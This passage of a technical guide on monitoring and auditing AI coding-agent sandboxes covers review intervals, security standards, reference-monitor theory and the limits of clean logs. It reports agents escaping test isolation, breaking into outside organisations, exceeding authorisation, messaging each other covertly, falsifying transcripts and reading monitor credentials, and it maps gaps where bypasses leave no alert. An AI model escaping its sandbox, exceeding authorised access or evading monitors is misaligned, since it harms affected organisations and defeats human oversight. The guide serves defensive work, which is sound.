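| Conditions | The `Makefile` and setup script match the template, and the session contains no other refusal |
| Reason | `make setup` tries to install a formatting check |
| Owner | Maintainer of the setup script |
| Expires | After 30 days, or earlier if the setup script changes |
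| Still recorded | Every event, and a daily count of suppressed alerts |

An exclusion added to an alert rule is likely to stay if it has no expiry date. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when they narrowed the collection's only rule for a particular attack technique, so maintainers do not seem to have reviewed the riskiest exclusions first.

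One rule detects programs that load a Windows library used for backup copies. Ransomware often interferes with these copies before encrypting files. The rule's maintainers excluded everything in the `Program Files` directories and left a comment telling users to replace this exclusion with the exact applications they run. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people usually review a rule because it has raised an alert, and an exclusion removes that prompt. Someone is also responsible for adding an exclusion when the alerts become a nuisance, but no one is responsible for removing it later. They did not observe the maintainers at work, so this explanation fits the data but is unconfirmed. Some old exclusions are still correct, but 64.1% of the exclusions based on file paths would apply to any process that used a suitable file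 name, even one without special privileges.

The suppression rule for `make setup` has an expiry date, after which the alerts return unless the owner renews the rule. Before renewing it, the owner must look at the daily counts and a few of the suppressed sessions. If the owner leaves the team, the rule expires that day unless someone else takes it over. The team does not allow suppression rules for completed changes to protected paths. If a task legitimately needs such a change, a person makes it outside the session.

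## Deciding how often to review the records

An engineer on call has 15 minutes to accept an urgent alert. The owner of the `make setup` suppression rule has 30 days before having to look at what the rule hid. One review interval couldn't suit both jobs, so the invented team separates four activities:

- People respond to serious alerts as they arrive.
- Software checks each session when it ends, before anyone can merge its proposal.
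- People read minor events, and a sample of sessions that raised no alert, on a fixed schedule.
- People go over the path list and the alert rules every month, and whenever certain events call for it.

### How long an event waits

Suppose someone reviews the records every *T* hours. An event that happens *t* hours after one review waits *T* − *t* hours for the next. If events fall evenly over the interval, the waits range evenly from zero to *T*, so they average half of *T*. Handling time, *H*, runs from opening the record to having acted on it:

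- mean delay = *T*/2 + *H*
- longest delay = *T* + *H*

The table leaves out handling time. Its last column assumes that each session makes as many file, process and network requests as Joos and Pradel counted per task.

| Review | Mean wait | Longest wait | New sessions during the mean wait | Requests during the mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 21 | 0.6 million |
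| Daily | 12 hours | 24 hours | 500 | 14 million |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 7 days | 3,500 | 99 million |

The last column shows how much agents can do before anyone reviews the records. It doesn't estimate the expected damage, because most of those requests are harmless.

Real schedules are usually slower than the formula suggests. If a "daily" review runs only Monday to Friday, an event just after Friday's review waits 72 hours. If agents also work weekends, 43% of their events fall in that gap, and the mean wait rises from 12 hours to about 22.

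The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices the event at the first review after it happens. If the reviewer has a probability *s* of noticing it at each review, the mean delay becomes *T*(1/*s* − 1/2) + *H*. For a daily review with a 50% chance of noticing the event, that is 36 hours plus handling time. Even this is optimistic, because someone who has overlooked a record once, or has no reason to think it important, will probably overlook it again.

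### When no interval is short enough

A scheduled review can reliably prevent the harmful effect of a forbidden write only if *T* + *H* is less than *D*, where *T* is the time between reviews, *H* is the time it takes to handle a finding, and *D* is the time between the write and its effect. If *H* alone is longer than *D*, reviewing more often won't help, and the boundary has to block the write.

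A changed `.git/config` can affect the next Git command in the same session, perhaps seconds later. In session 0733, the `Makefile` edit came 53 seconds after the first refused write, so even an hourly review would almost certainly have been too late to stop it. But the edit could do little harm until a developer ran the proposed `Makefile`. Holding the proposal for review makes *D* as long as the reviewer needs, which helps more than reviewing more often.

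The team had marked the shared package cache "record only", but a new session starts every 86 seconds on average and may install whatever the last one left there. A daily review would help with cleanup but couldn't stop a bad package from spreading between sessions. The team therefore makes the cache read-only during sessions, and a separate program checks new packages and adds them each night. Until a package is added, some sessions will download it again.

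Harm from an agent's actions can spread quickly. During a security test, one of Anthropic's models published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was available for roughly an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An hourly review followed by ten minutes of handling would have led to action 40 minutes after publication on average. In the worst case, it would have taken 70 minutes, and the package would already have been gone.

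### What the common standards require

Teams often borrow a review interval from a security standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls originally written for federal information systems. Its control AU-6, in the current text given in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, requires an organisation to review audit records at an "organization-defined frequency" for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity. The organisation must also report its findings to named people or roles and adjust the level of review when the risk changes.

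SI-7, the file integrity control in SP 800-53, requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to the software, firmware and information that the organisation has listed. An enhancement, SI-7(1), adds checks at startup, at chosen events or at a set frequency. The organisation chooses that frequency, so a weekly review needs a justification beyond SP 800-53.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, is more definite because it has a narrower purpose. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the intent of PCI DSS requirement 10?* (2014) describes the aim of the standard's logging rules as an accurate, unaltered record of activity in the systems that hold cardholder data. Requirement 10.4.1 makes daily log review compulsory for certain events and systems, and 10.4.2 lets the organisation set the frequency for the rest, as the council's *To which devices does PCI DSS Requirement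 10.4.2 apply?* explains. Under the accompanying guidance, reproduced by WithPCI, daily review includes holidays. Requirement 11.5.2 calls for comparing critical files at least once a week.

The CIS Controls are a list of safeguards for organisations of any kind. Safeguard 8.11, in the wording given by the security company Tripwire, calls for log reviews at least weekly. The reason, according to the Center for Internet Security's *CIS Control 8*, is that many organisations keep logs for compliance but rarely analyse them, and attackers know this and sometimes control a machine for months or years.

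A weekly file comparison makes sense for a payment server whose program files should rarely change, but not for the team's workspaces, because the team deletes almost all of them before the week ends. For workspaces, the comparison has to run after each session. The daily log review suits them better, since the log server remains after the sessions end.

### NIST's documents on agents in 2026

In January, NIST requested comments on the security of AI agents, as Collins (2026) reported in *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*. It was also adapting SP 800-53 to AI, but the outline it circulated that month dealt with predictive AI. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

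On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The practices can also apply to organisations that only use such agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The ones most useful for planning reviews are tied to specific events. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should have a shutdown policy for monitor outages. Before restarting agents, they should confirm that monitors, logging and network limits work.

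The team should be careful about borrowing the document's central definition. A "control incident" is a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromises the operator's controls. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection because it counts them as instructed. If the agent in session 0733 was following a planted instruction, a reviewer who looked only for control incidents could have set the session aside.

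On 27 October, NIST published principles for agent identity that include a tamper-evident record the agent cannot alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its incident response guide for AI and may update its log management guide.

### Detecting late and telling late

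Detection delay is the time between an event and someone recognising it, and notification delay is the time from then until the affected party hears about it. Two cases from 2026 had very different proportions of each.

The package incident was one of three in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during security tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

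The second case involved an experimental OpenAI model that had to find government spending per person on skin medicines in parts of Victoria, Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the model had trouble finding the figures and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". The model gained non-public access to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and wrote files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

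| | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | April, for the earliest incidents | 18 June |
| Developer recognised it | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Developer notified those affected | 27 July | 10 September |
| Detection delay | 85 to 114 days | Up to 55 days |
| Notification delay | 3 days | At least 29 days |

The Anthropic dates come from the company. The August and September dates for Medicare come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

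Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found all three incidents within a day of starting. The records from April had been available for months, but nobody had searched them for signs that a supposedly isolated model had reached the internet. Anthropic says real-time log monitoring would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. That is likely, provided the monitoring had included a rule to detect internet access.

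Faster detection could have shortened the Medicare case by at most 55 of its 84 days, because OpenAI already knew about the breach for the other 29. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He now thinks it is better to share partial information.

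Even after the wait, OpenAI's account was not reliable. OpenAI said in a September email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the later statement reported by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

The email reached a public inbox at 2.42am on a Thursday, but staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, did not see it until a "daily sweep" almost 36 hours later. Evenly spaced daily sweeps would have limited the wait to 24 hours, so either the sweeps were irregular or one missed the message. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the inbox also attracted hoaxes. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, more than five days after the email arrived.

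OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the June activity and paged staff, but the company could have designed the monitor around that known incident. A newer case is better evidence. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the inquiry real-time monitoring had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours.

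The invented team sets separate deadlines for the two delays. Whoever accepts an urgent case must tell the owner of any affected system within 24 hours, even if the cause is still unclear, and keep trying until a person acknowledges the message. Outsiders send reports to an address that opens a "same day" case for each message, so nobody has to remember to check an inbox.

### Sampling quiet sessions

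Reviewers who read only the sessions their rules selected will have trouble discovering what the rules miss. Each week, the team therefore draws a random sample of 50 quiet sessions, which are sessions that raised no alert. The sample provides ten for each working day and includes sessions from the weekend. At ten minutes each, the reviews take a little over eight hours.

The reviewer compares the task, tool calls, recorded events and proposed change. Did the agent do anything the task doesn't explain, and does the log contain everything it should? If a share *p* of quiet sessions has a particular problem, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*:

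| Quiet sessions with the problem | Chance in one week (50 read) | Chance in four weeks (200 read) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 18% |

With a sample this size, a reviewer can find common faults, such as a helper program whose writes never reach the log, but will probably miss rare ones. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A reviewer would have had to read about 15,000 runs, chosen at random, to have an even chance of finding at least one of the six. Finding rare events calls for checking every record for something specific, such as a process writing to a path outside its workspace.

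The team must select sessions at random, because people tend to choose ones that look interesting or short. If a reviewer also wants to read the longest sessions, the team records those separately so that the random sample still gives a fair estimate of how common a problem is.

### How long to keep the records

CIS safeguard 8.10 requires audit logs to be kept for at least 90 days. PCI DSS requires keeping them for twelve months, with the latest three immediately available, according to Motadata, a vendor of monitoring software.

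Keeping records for only 90 days would have been risky in the cases above. Anthropic's earliest incidents were between 85 and 114 days old when it found them, so some of the records might have expired. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security vendor's co-founder argues for longer retention and gives another case, in which Google took about four months to confirm a breach. His business benefits from such advice, but the dates support it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now reviewing tests back to November 2025. It can do this only because it kept nearly a year of records.

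Records need to be read in time, as well as kept. OpenAI says it is spending over US$500,000 a day reviewing around 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age.

The team keeps event records and tool logs for twelve months, with the latest three months immediately searchable. If each session produces two megabytes, a year of records takes up about 730 gigabytes. The team keeps old versions of the rules and the path list for just as long, because without them nobody can tell whether a missing event means nothing happened or no rule covered it. It deletes stored copies of sensitive files such as `~/.bashrc` after 30 days, but keeps anything that belongs to an open case until the case closes.

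### The invented team's schedule

| Activity | When | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an urgent alert | Within 15 minutes, at any hour | Security engineer on call |
| Compare files, check that the records are complete and grade the session | When the session's last process ends | Software, which holds the proposal until it finishes |
| Read "same day" cases | Twice a day, including weekends | Reviewer on duty |
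| Read routine cases | Every working day | Repository maintainer |
| Read ten quiet sessions | Every working day | Reviewer on duty |
| Look through counts of "record only" refusals | Weekly | Repository maintainer |
| Review the path list, alert rules and suppression rules | Monthly | Maintainer and security engineer together |

Routine cases can wait over a weekend because the boundary blocked the writes and the end-of-session comparison showed no changes to protected paths. In the monthly review, the reviewer starts with the writable files and checks again which programs read or run each one.

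Some events call for an extra review straight away. AU-6 provides for this, and its discussion text, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, says that new information may change the frequency, scope or depth of review. The team uses five triggers:

- **A new model or a new version of the agent program.** The team gives it only 50 sessions a day at first, and reviewers read 20 of those each day for three days. A problem that affects one session in 20 has about a 95% chance of appearing among the 60 they read.
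- **A changed alert rule.** The log server runs the new rule over the last three months of records. If the rule finds something old, the team opens a case as though the event had just happened.
- **A changed path list, sandbox setting or build tool.** The maintainer checks the next day's refusals for sudden rises and for paths where refusals have stopped.
- **A sensor outage.** The platform engineer confirms that every sensor is recording before new sessions start on that host.
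- **A new kind of incident elsewhere.** Within two working days, someone turns the published account into a question and searches the team's own records for it.

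## Why an empty alert log does not rule out a bypass

Suppose a day passes and none of the invented team's 1,000 sessions raises an alert. The team would like to report that no agent got past the boundary, but an empty log doesn't establish that. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A log can contain only what its sensors observe.
2. Nobody can list every route out of a workspace.
3. Tests cover routes that somebody has already thought of.
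4. A quiet log is therefore good evidence about the tested routes and almost no evidence about the others.

### Checking every system call

An engineer might object that a list of routes is unnecessary because every program has to go through the kernel to open a file, so a sensor that checked every system call would detect every write.

The idea goes back to a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It can compare the attempt with a table that has a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements:

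- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

One of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is "complete mediation", which requires a system to check every access to every object. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, describes an operating system monitor of this kind, which authorises requests such as system calls.

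The objection is largely right for file writes on one machine. A read-only mount on `.git/hooks` blocks writes even if nobody knows which programs might attempt them.

Complete mediation is hard to achieve. Anderson describes a Honeywell computer that kept each user's program within its own area of memory. When the program needed input or output, it called the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction suspended. An agent's built-in file tool is in a similar position because it acts for the model but runs outside the sandbox. Anderson argued that any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.

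The Honeywell operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code. A single flaw could defeat both the boundary and a sensor in the same kernel. Researchers have proved that a far smaller kernel, seL4, meets its specification, but coding agents generally run on Linux, macOS or Windows. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* reproduces Saltzer and Schroeder's warning that flaws in design and construction provide paths around the intended restrictions, even in systems built with security as an important aim. That warning still applies to large general-purpose systems.

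A check on system calls also covers only the machine it runs on. When an agent sends a request to a package service, another computer carries it out under its own kernel. Even on the agent's machine, the check covers operations but not their meaning. In session 0733, the write that put a suspicious line into the `Makefile` used the same system calls as any useful edit.

### Listing every route

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it passed nothing to its owner. The program could leak data in obvious ways, such as saving a file or sending a message. It could also hide data in the bill for its services, which it has to send anyway, or vary how heavily it used the machine so that another program could read the pattern. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, because nobody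 intended it to carry information.

Lampson was concerned with secrets and the hypothetical team mostly with writes, but both need a list of ways out. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why nobody can show that such a list is complete. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so a proof would have to show that someone had anticipated every possible threat.

One objection is that the team doesn't need the list, because it can block everything and then write down the few exceptions it allows. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this approach, which they call "fail-safe defaults", and NVIDIA's fourth tier follows the same principle by blocking whatever nobody has approved. In the extreme version, which Lampson called total isolation, a confined program can't call any other program. This works, but it rules out most useful programs.

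The hypothetical team's agents need at least three openings: one to the language model, one to a source of packages, and one for proposing changes. Listing everything an agent could affect through these openings is much harder than listing the openings themselves, because it depends on software that the team neither wrote nor runs. Under Lampson's rule, any untrusted program that a confined program calls must be confined too. If the team applied this rule strictly, it would have to extend its boundary around the package service, the build server and every developer's laptop.

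Denying all access by default is still worthwhile because it leaves people a few allowed exceptions to study instead of an endless search for gaps. It doesn't show what an agent could reach through each exception.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that observes every step of a session can't enforce every policy. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that follow a program's steps as it runs and stop it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

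- Whether a run obeys the policy depends on that run alone, not on a comparison with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing it does later can repair this.
- A run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

If *P*(σ) means that a run σ obeys the policy, the last two conditions are:

- if *P*(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then *P*(τσ) is false for every continuation σ
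- if *P*(σ) is false, then *P*(τ) is false for some finite beginning τ of σ

Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. "No process in this session writes to `.git/hooks`" is one of them.

A monitor cannot tell from a single run whether a session's output reveals anything about a secret file. That depends on whether the output would have been different if the secret had been different, so checking it requires comparing runs. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding uploads after an agent has read the file, but this also blocks some harmless work. Tether's file labels work this way.

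The session's steps are not enough to establish that the proposed `Makefile` will do no harm, because any harm would occur in a later run on a developer's machine.

Schneider's result sets an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce. A monitor may still fail to enforce a safety property, for example because the relevant steps happen where it can't observe them. The result doesn't cover methods that use other information, which is one reason the team has people read proposals as well as logs.

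### Kinds of gap

The table sorts the ways in which a bypass can leave a log free of alerts.

| Kind of gap | What the log may contain | What might still reveal the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Tools outside the boundary | A successful tool call, or nothing | A file comparison after the session |
| Permitted writes that a trusted program later acts on | An ordinary edit | A reviewer who reads the change |
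| Permitted services with wider reach | A request to an approved address | The service's own records |
| Exceptions in the settings | A command that succeeded | A check of the settings in force |
| Lost events | Nothing, or a marker that events are missing | A second sensor that fails under different conditions |
| A compromised sensor | False or incomplete records | Records kept where the agent could not reach them |

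The `Makefile` edit in session 0733 belongs in the second row. The session raised an alert only because of the two refusals before the edit.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only part of a session, even when it is on. The built-in file tools, hooks and MCP servers run outside it. Anthropic lists several other helpers that also run outside it with the user's full access, including language servers (background programs that analyse code), plugin monitors, the command that fills the status line and the helper that supplies an API key. The built-in Read tool can sometimes open a file that sandboxed commands may not read, and the list of approved network domains doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. On native Windows, commands run without the sandbox.

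Other agent programs have similar gaps. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all connected to the same model. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, to test what each program would block regardless of what a model decided to do. In the others, the model made its own choices. The table shows some of the results. In "permissive mode", the program doesn't ask for approval.

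| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file tool refuses a write outside the workspace, even in permissive mode | No | No | Yes |
| A shell command can make the same write in permissive mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model contacted an internal network host | 0 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |
| The agent can rewrite its own transcript in permissive mode | Yes | Yes | No, because a command filter stopped it |

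Gemini CLI has the strictest file tool of the three, but the model ended up writing the file through the shell in all five runs where it made the choices. In four of those runs, the file tool refused first. In the fifth, it refused nothing, so a log of its refusals would have been empty even though the model had written outside the workspace.

These results come from particular versions and settings. By default, Codex CLI runs commands in a kernel sandbox, while Claude Code, as tested, asked for approval. The invented team runs the whole agent program in a container, which limits the damage from this kind of gap. But inside the container, the file tool can reach any protected path that only the sandbox blocks, so the team also needs its permission rules and the comparison after each session.

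An exception in the settings can permit more than its author intended. In Claude Code, if retries are on, a rule that lets a command run without a prompt also approves retrying that command outside the sandbox. The effect of a setting can also change between versions. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.285 a project's settings could turn these retries back on after a user had turned them off in their own settings. The team has turned retries off in an administrator's file and records the program's version with every session.

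A full queue is a familiar cause of lost events, but a record can also be wrong about when a process ended. Li and colleagues found that in all five runs, Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task reported success while the process kept running. If the invented team relied on such a report, it could compare the files too early and miss a later write. The host therefore checks that no process remains in the container before it starts the comparison. Checking the list of running processes at intervals isn't reliable enough by itself, since Li and colleagues missed one of fifteen short-lived helper processes that way.

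**A compromised sensor.** The invented team already treats the agent program's own log as context, not as proof of what happened to files. The same caution applies to transcripts, which the agent program also writes. Li and colleagues placed a forged record in a saved session, and all three programs they tested accepted it as a message from the user on resuming, in all eight runs of each program. A reviewer who relied on that transcript might conclude that a person had asked for something the agent did unprompted. Li and colleagues also looked for 116 operating system protections and functions in agents and judged 65 to be missing, including an audit record that the agent can't tamper with.

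### Tests that find nothing

Testing has the same limitation as logging, because whoever plans a seeded test has to know of the route it uses.

A skilled attacker hired to test a system often finds a route that its owners had never considered, so tests can cover more than the known routes. The team can then close the new route or place a sensor on it. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Anderson wrote about "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system with its owner's consent. He said their results depend heavily on who is on the team, and that an unsuccessful attempt leaves the state of the system's security "unknown". In 1972 this was a theoretical worry, because no tiger team he knew of had ever failed.

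In network tests by Li and colleagues, the model never tried to contact the internal host in five runs with Claude Code. A log of those runs would have been clean, and an observer might have concluded that the boundary worked. But when a script issued the command, it reached the host, so the route had been open all along.

Five runs are also weak evidence of what the model will do next time. Under the 95% Wilson interval, which Li and colleagues also use, seeing no attempts in five runs is compatible with a model that tries in up to 43% of runs.

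### Eleven quiet days in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing without direct internet access reached the internet through a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and some of them broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report lists what happened and when the company noticed. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
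| 12 May | Began leaving messages for each other on the package service | |
| 26 May | Reached outside addresses through the service | Around this time, an internal team noticed messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service | An alert on 5 July led responders to a serious compromise, and they rebuilt the service |
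| 7 July | Started new test runs | OpenAI had allowed the tests to resume |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again, through a different flaw | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert at 12:03 led staff to begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion |

The signals before July pose a different problem from a silent log. The alert of 27 June arrived, and responders traced it to the right test, but they underestimated it. Better sensors would not have changed the decision to let the test continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs in this period and failed to act on them.

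The days after the rebuild better fit the argument about unknown routes. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed, which would have encouraged anyone checking the repair. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet through a flaw nobody at OpenAI had known about. The next alert in the company's timeline came eleven and a half days after that.

Researchers from two nonprofits that study AI risks later spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

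The alert on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI's own systems that was separate from the attack on Hugging Face and, according to OpenAI, had not contributed to it. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to replace them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that the credentials had already been revoked, which is how OpenAI discovered its own role in the attack. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion four days earlier.

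OpenAI says the monitor it now runs over its models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Like the company's claim about the Medicare portal, this one concerns an incident OpenAI had already studied, so it doesn't show how the monitor would perform on a still-unknown route.

By 19 July the agents had also read credentials belonging to the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. From then on, OpenAI had less reason to treat a lack of alerts from that tool as evidence that no bypass had occurred, although reading a credential does not by itself disable a sensor.

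### Absence of evidence is still evidence

An empty alert log is still some evidence against a bypass. If a bypass would probably have caused an alert, the lack of one makes a bypass less likely.

METR's investigation contains a careful example of this reasoning. Many agents had wanted to falsify their transcripts, and METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained deliberately falsified tool calls. All the successful falsifications it found were small tests and easy to spot. METR concedes that a sufficiently successful falsification might leave no sign in the transcript, but argues that agents would probably have gone through intermediate stages first, and it found none. This inference is reasonable because METR had a record in which those stages could have appeared, whereas a route with no sensor produces no such record.

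Suppose a session installs an unfamiliar package and ends without an alert. Before checking the log, the invented team puts the chance of a bypass in this session at 1%, higher than its guess for ordinary sessions. It also assumes that 90% of this risk lies on routes where its sensors have a sensitivity of 95%, and the other 10% on routes that no sensor covers.

- overall sensitivity = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 0% = 85.5%
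- chance of missing a bypass = 100% − 85.5% = 14.5%
- risk after a quiet log = (0.01 × 0.145) / (0.01 × 0.145 + 0.99) ≈ 0.15%

The last line uses Bayes' theorem and leaves out false alarms. Including them would barely change the answer, since the stricter rule's false-alarm rate is only 0.2%. The empty log lowers the estimated probability of a bypass from 1% to about 0.15%.

The monitor misses 14.5% of bypasses, with 4.5 percentage points coming from observed routes and 10 from routes that no sensor observes. Unobserved routes therefore account for about 69% of missed bypasses, although they carried only 10% of the risk at the start.

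More sessions without an alert don't reduce that remainder much. Suppose a fault in the team's template would cause the same bypass in two sessions, and both end without an alert. If the sensors have an independent 95% chance of detecting the bypass each time on an observed route, the chance of missing it twice is 0.25% there but still 100% on an unobserved route. About 98% of the remaining risk now lies on unobserved routes, so a third session without an alert would change little.

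Small risks also add up over many sessions. If an ordinary session has a 0.1% risk of a bypass, the team can expect one bypass a day across its 1,000 daily sessions and will miss about one a week.

### The number nobody has measured

The team can estimate the 95% sensitivity with seeded tests, but the 10% is a guess because no one has measured what share of bypass risk lies on routes without a sensor. The result depends heavily on that share, so the next table varies it and keeps the 1% prior and the 95% sensitivity fixed.

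| Share of risk on unobserved routes | Overall sensitivity | Risk after a quiet log | Share of missed bypasses on unobserved routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 1% | 94% | 0.06% | 17% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 0.15% | 69% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 0.34% | 90% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.53% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

If a team doesn't know whether the share is 1% or 50%, the remaining risk could be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.53%, almost a ninefold difference. In the last row, the log provides no evidence because it would have been empty whether or not a bypass occurred.

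Better sensors on the known routes don't reduce the risk from unobserved ones. If unobserved routes account for 10% of the risk, raising sensitivity from 95% to 100% lowers the remaining risk from 0.15% to 0.10%. Halving the share of risk on unobserved routes would achieve about the same. For a team whose sensors already perform well, finding and closing one more unobserved route is probably a better use of a week than refining the alert rules.

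Counting published incidents would probably underestimate the share of bypasses that use routes the team's sensors don't cover. People publish only the incidents that somebody detected, so the sample would leave out undetected bypasses, which are the ones that matter here. The incidents would also come from other organisations' workspaces, which have different openings.

The share isn't fixed, either. An agent that keeps looking after a refusal moves on to routes the team hasn't closed, so blocking known routes can push more of the remaining attempts onto unknown ones. In OpenAI's tests, agents were more likely to join the improvised message board the longer they were allowed to work. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A prior based on easy tasks may therefore be too low for a session whose agent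 is stuck. The invented team's reviewers now also read quiet sessions that ran unusually long or failed their task, separately from the random sample.

The team can also depend less on the guess by limiting the harm a bypass could do. Lampson similarly suggested limiting how much information a covert channel could carry when closing it was impractical. The team gives each session credentials that work only for its own copy of the repository and expire when the session ends. If an agent gets out by a route nobody has thought of, those credentials still won't give it access to the other 999 sessions.

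## Testing the monitor and stating what it has shown

The quiet-log calculation assumed a sensitivity of 95%, which seeded tests can replace with a measured value. For each test, the team first checks that the boundary is on, because a result obtained with it off is of little use for judging normal sessions. After the test, the team checks whether a record, an alert and a sensible response followed.

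### Confirming that the boundary is on

Anthropic documents a short check for Claude Code's sandbox. The user asks Claude to run a few commands, including one that tries to create `sandbox-probe` in the home directory. If the sandbox is working and nobody has allowed writes to the home directory, that command fails. If Claude then asks to retry it outside the sandbox, the user should decline. If the file appears, the user deletes it and runs `/sandbox` to check whether the sandbox is on and its required packages are installed.

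Claude has to run the commands. Commands that a user types at the program's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so the write would succeed even if the sandbox were working. Before version 2.1.260, typed commands always ran inside the sandbox if an administrator or user had turned off retries outside it. An engineer who learned the check on an old version could therefore misread the result on a new one.

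The invented team can't do this by hand 1,000 times a day, and a startup hook can't do it for them because hooks also run outside the sandbox. So the team instructs the agent in its prompt to run a small probe script as its first shell command. The script tries to create one file in `.git/hooks`, where the sandbox should block it, and another in `build/`, where it should succeed.

The test includes a second write because the first can fail for reasons other than the sandbox blocking it. For example, if bubblewrap cannot start, no sandboxed command runs and neither file appears. The error code also helps, since a write the sandbox blocks should fail with `EROFS`.

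### A health signal for the sandbox

If its sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Writes that the sandbox would have refused then succeed, and no refusals for them appear in the audit log. A reviewer who looked only at refusals might conclude that the agents on that host were the best behaved. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation mentions a warning when the sandbox cannot start, but nobody would see it in an unattended session.

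Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. Turning off retries doesn't have the same effect, because that setting applies only while the sandbox is running. The team adds `failIfUnavailable` to the administrator's file where it turned off retries.

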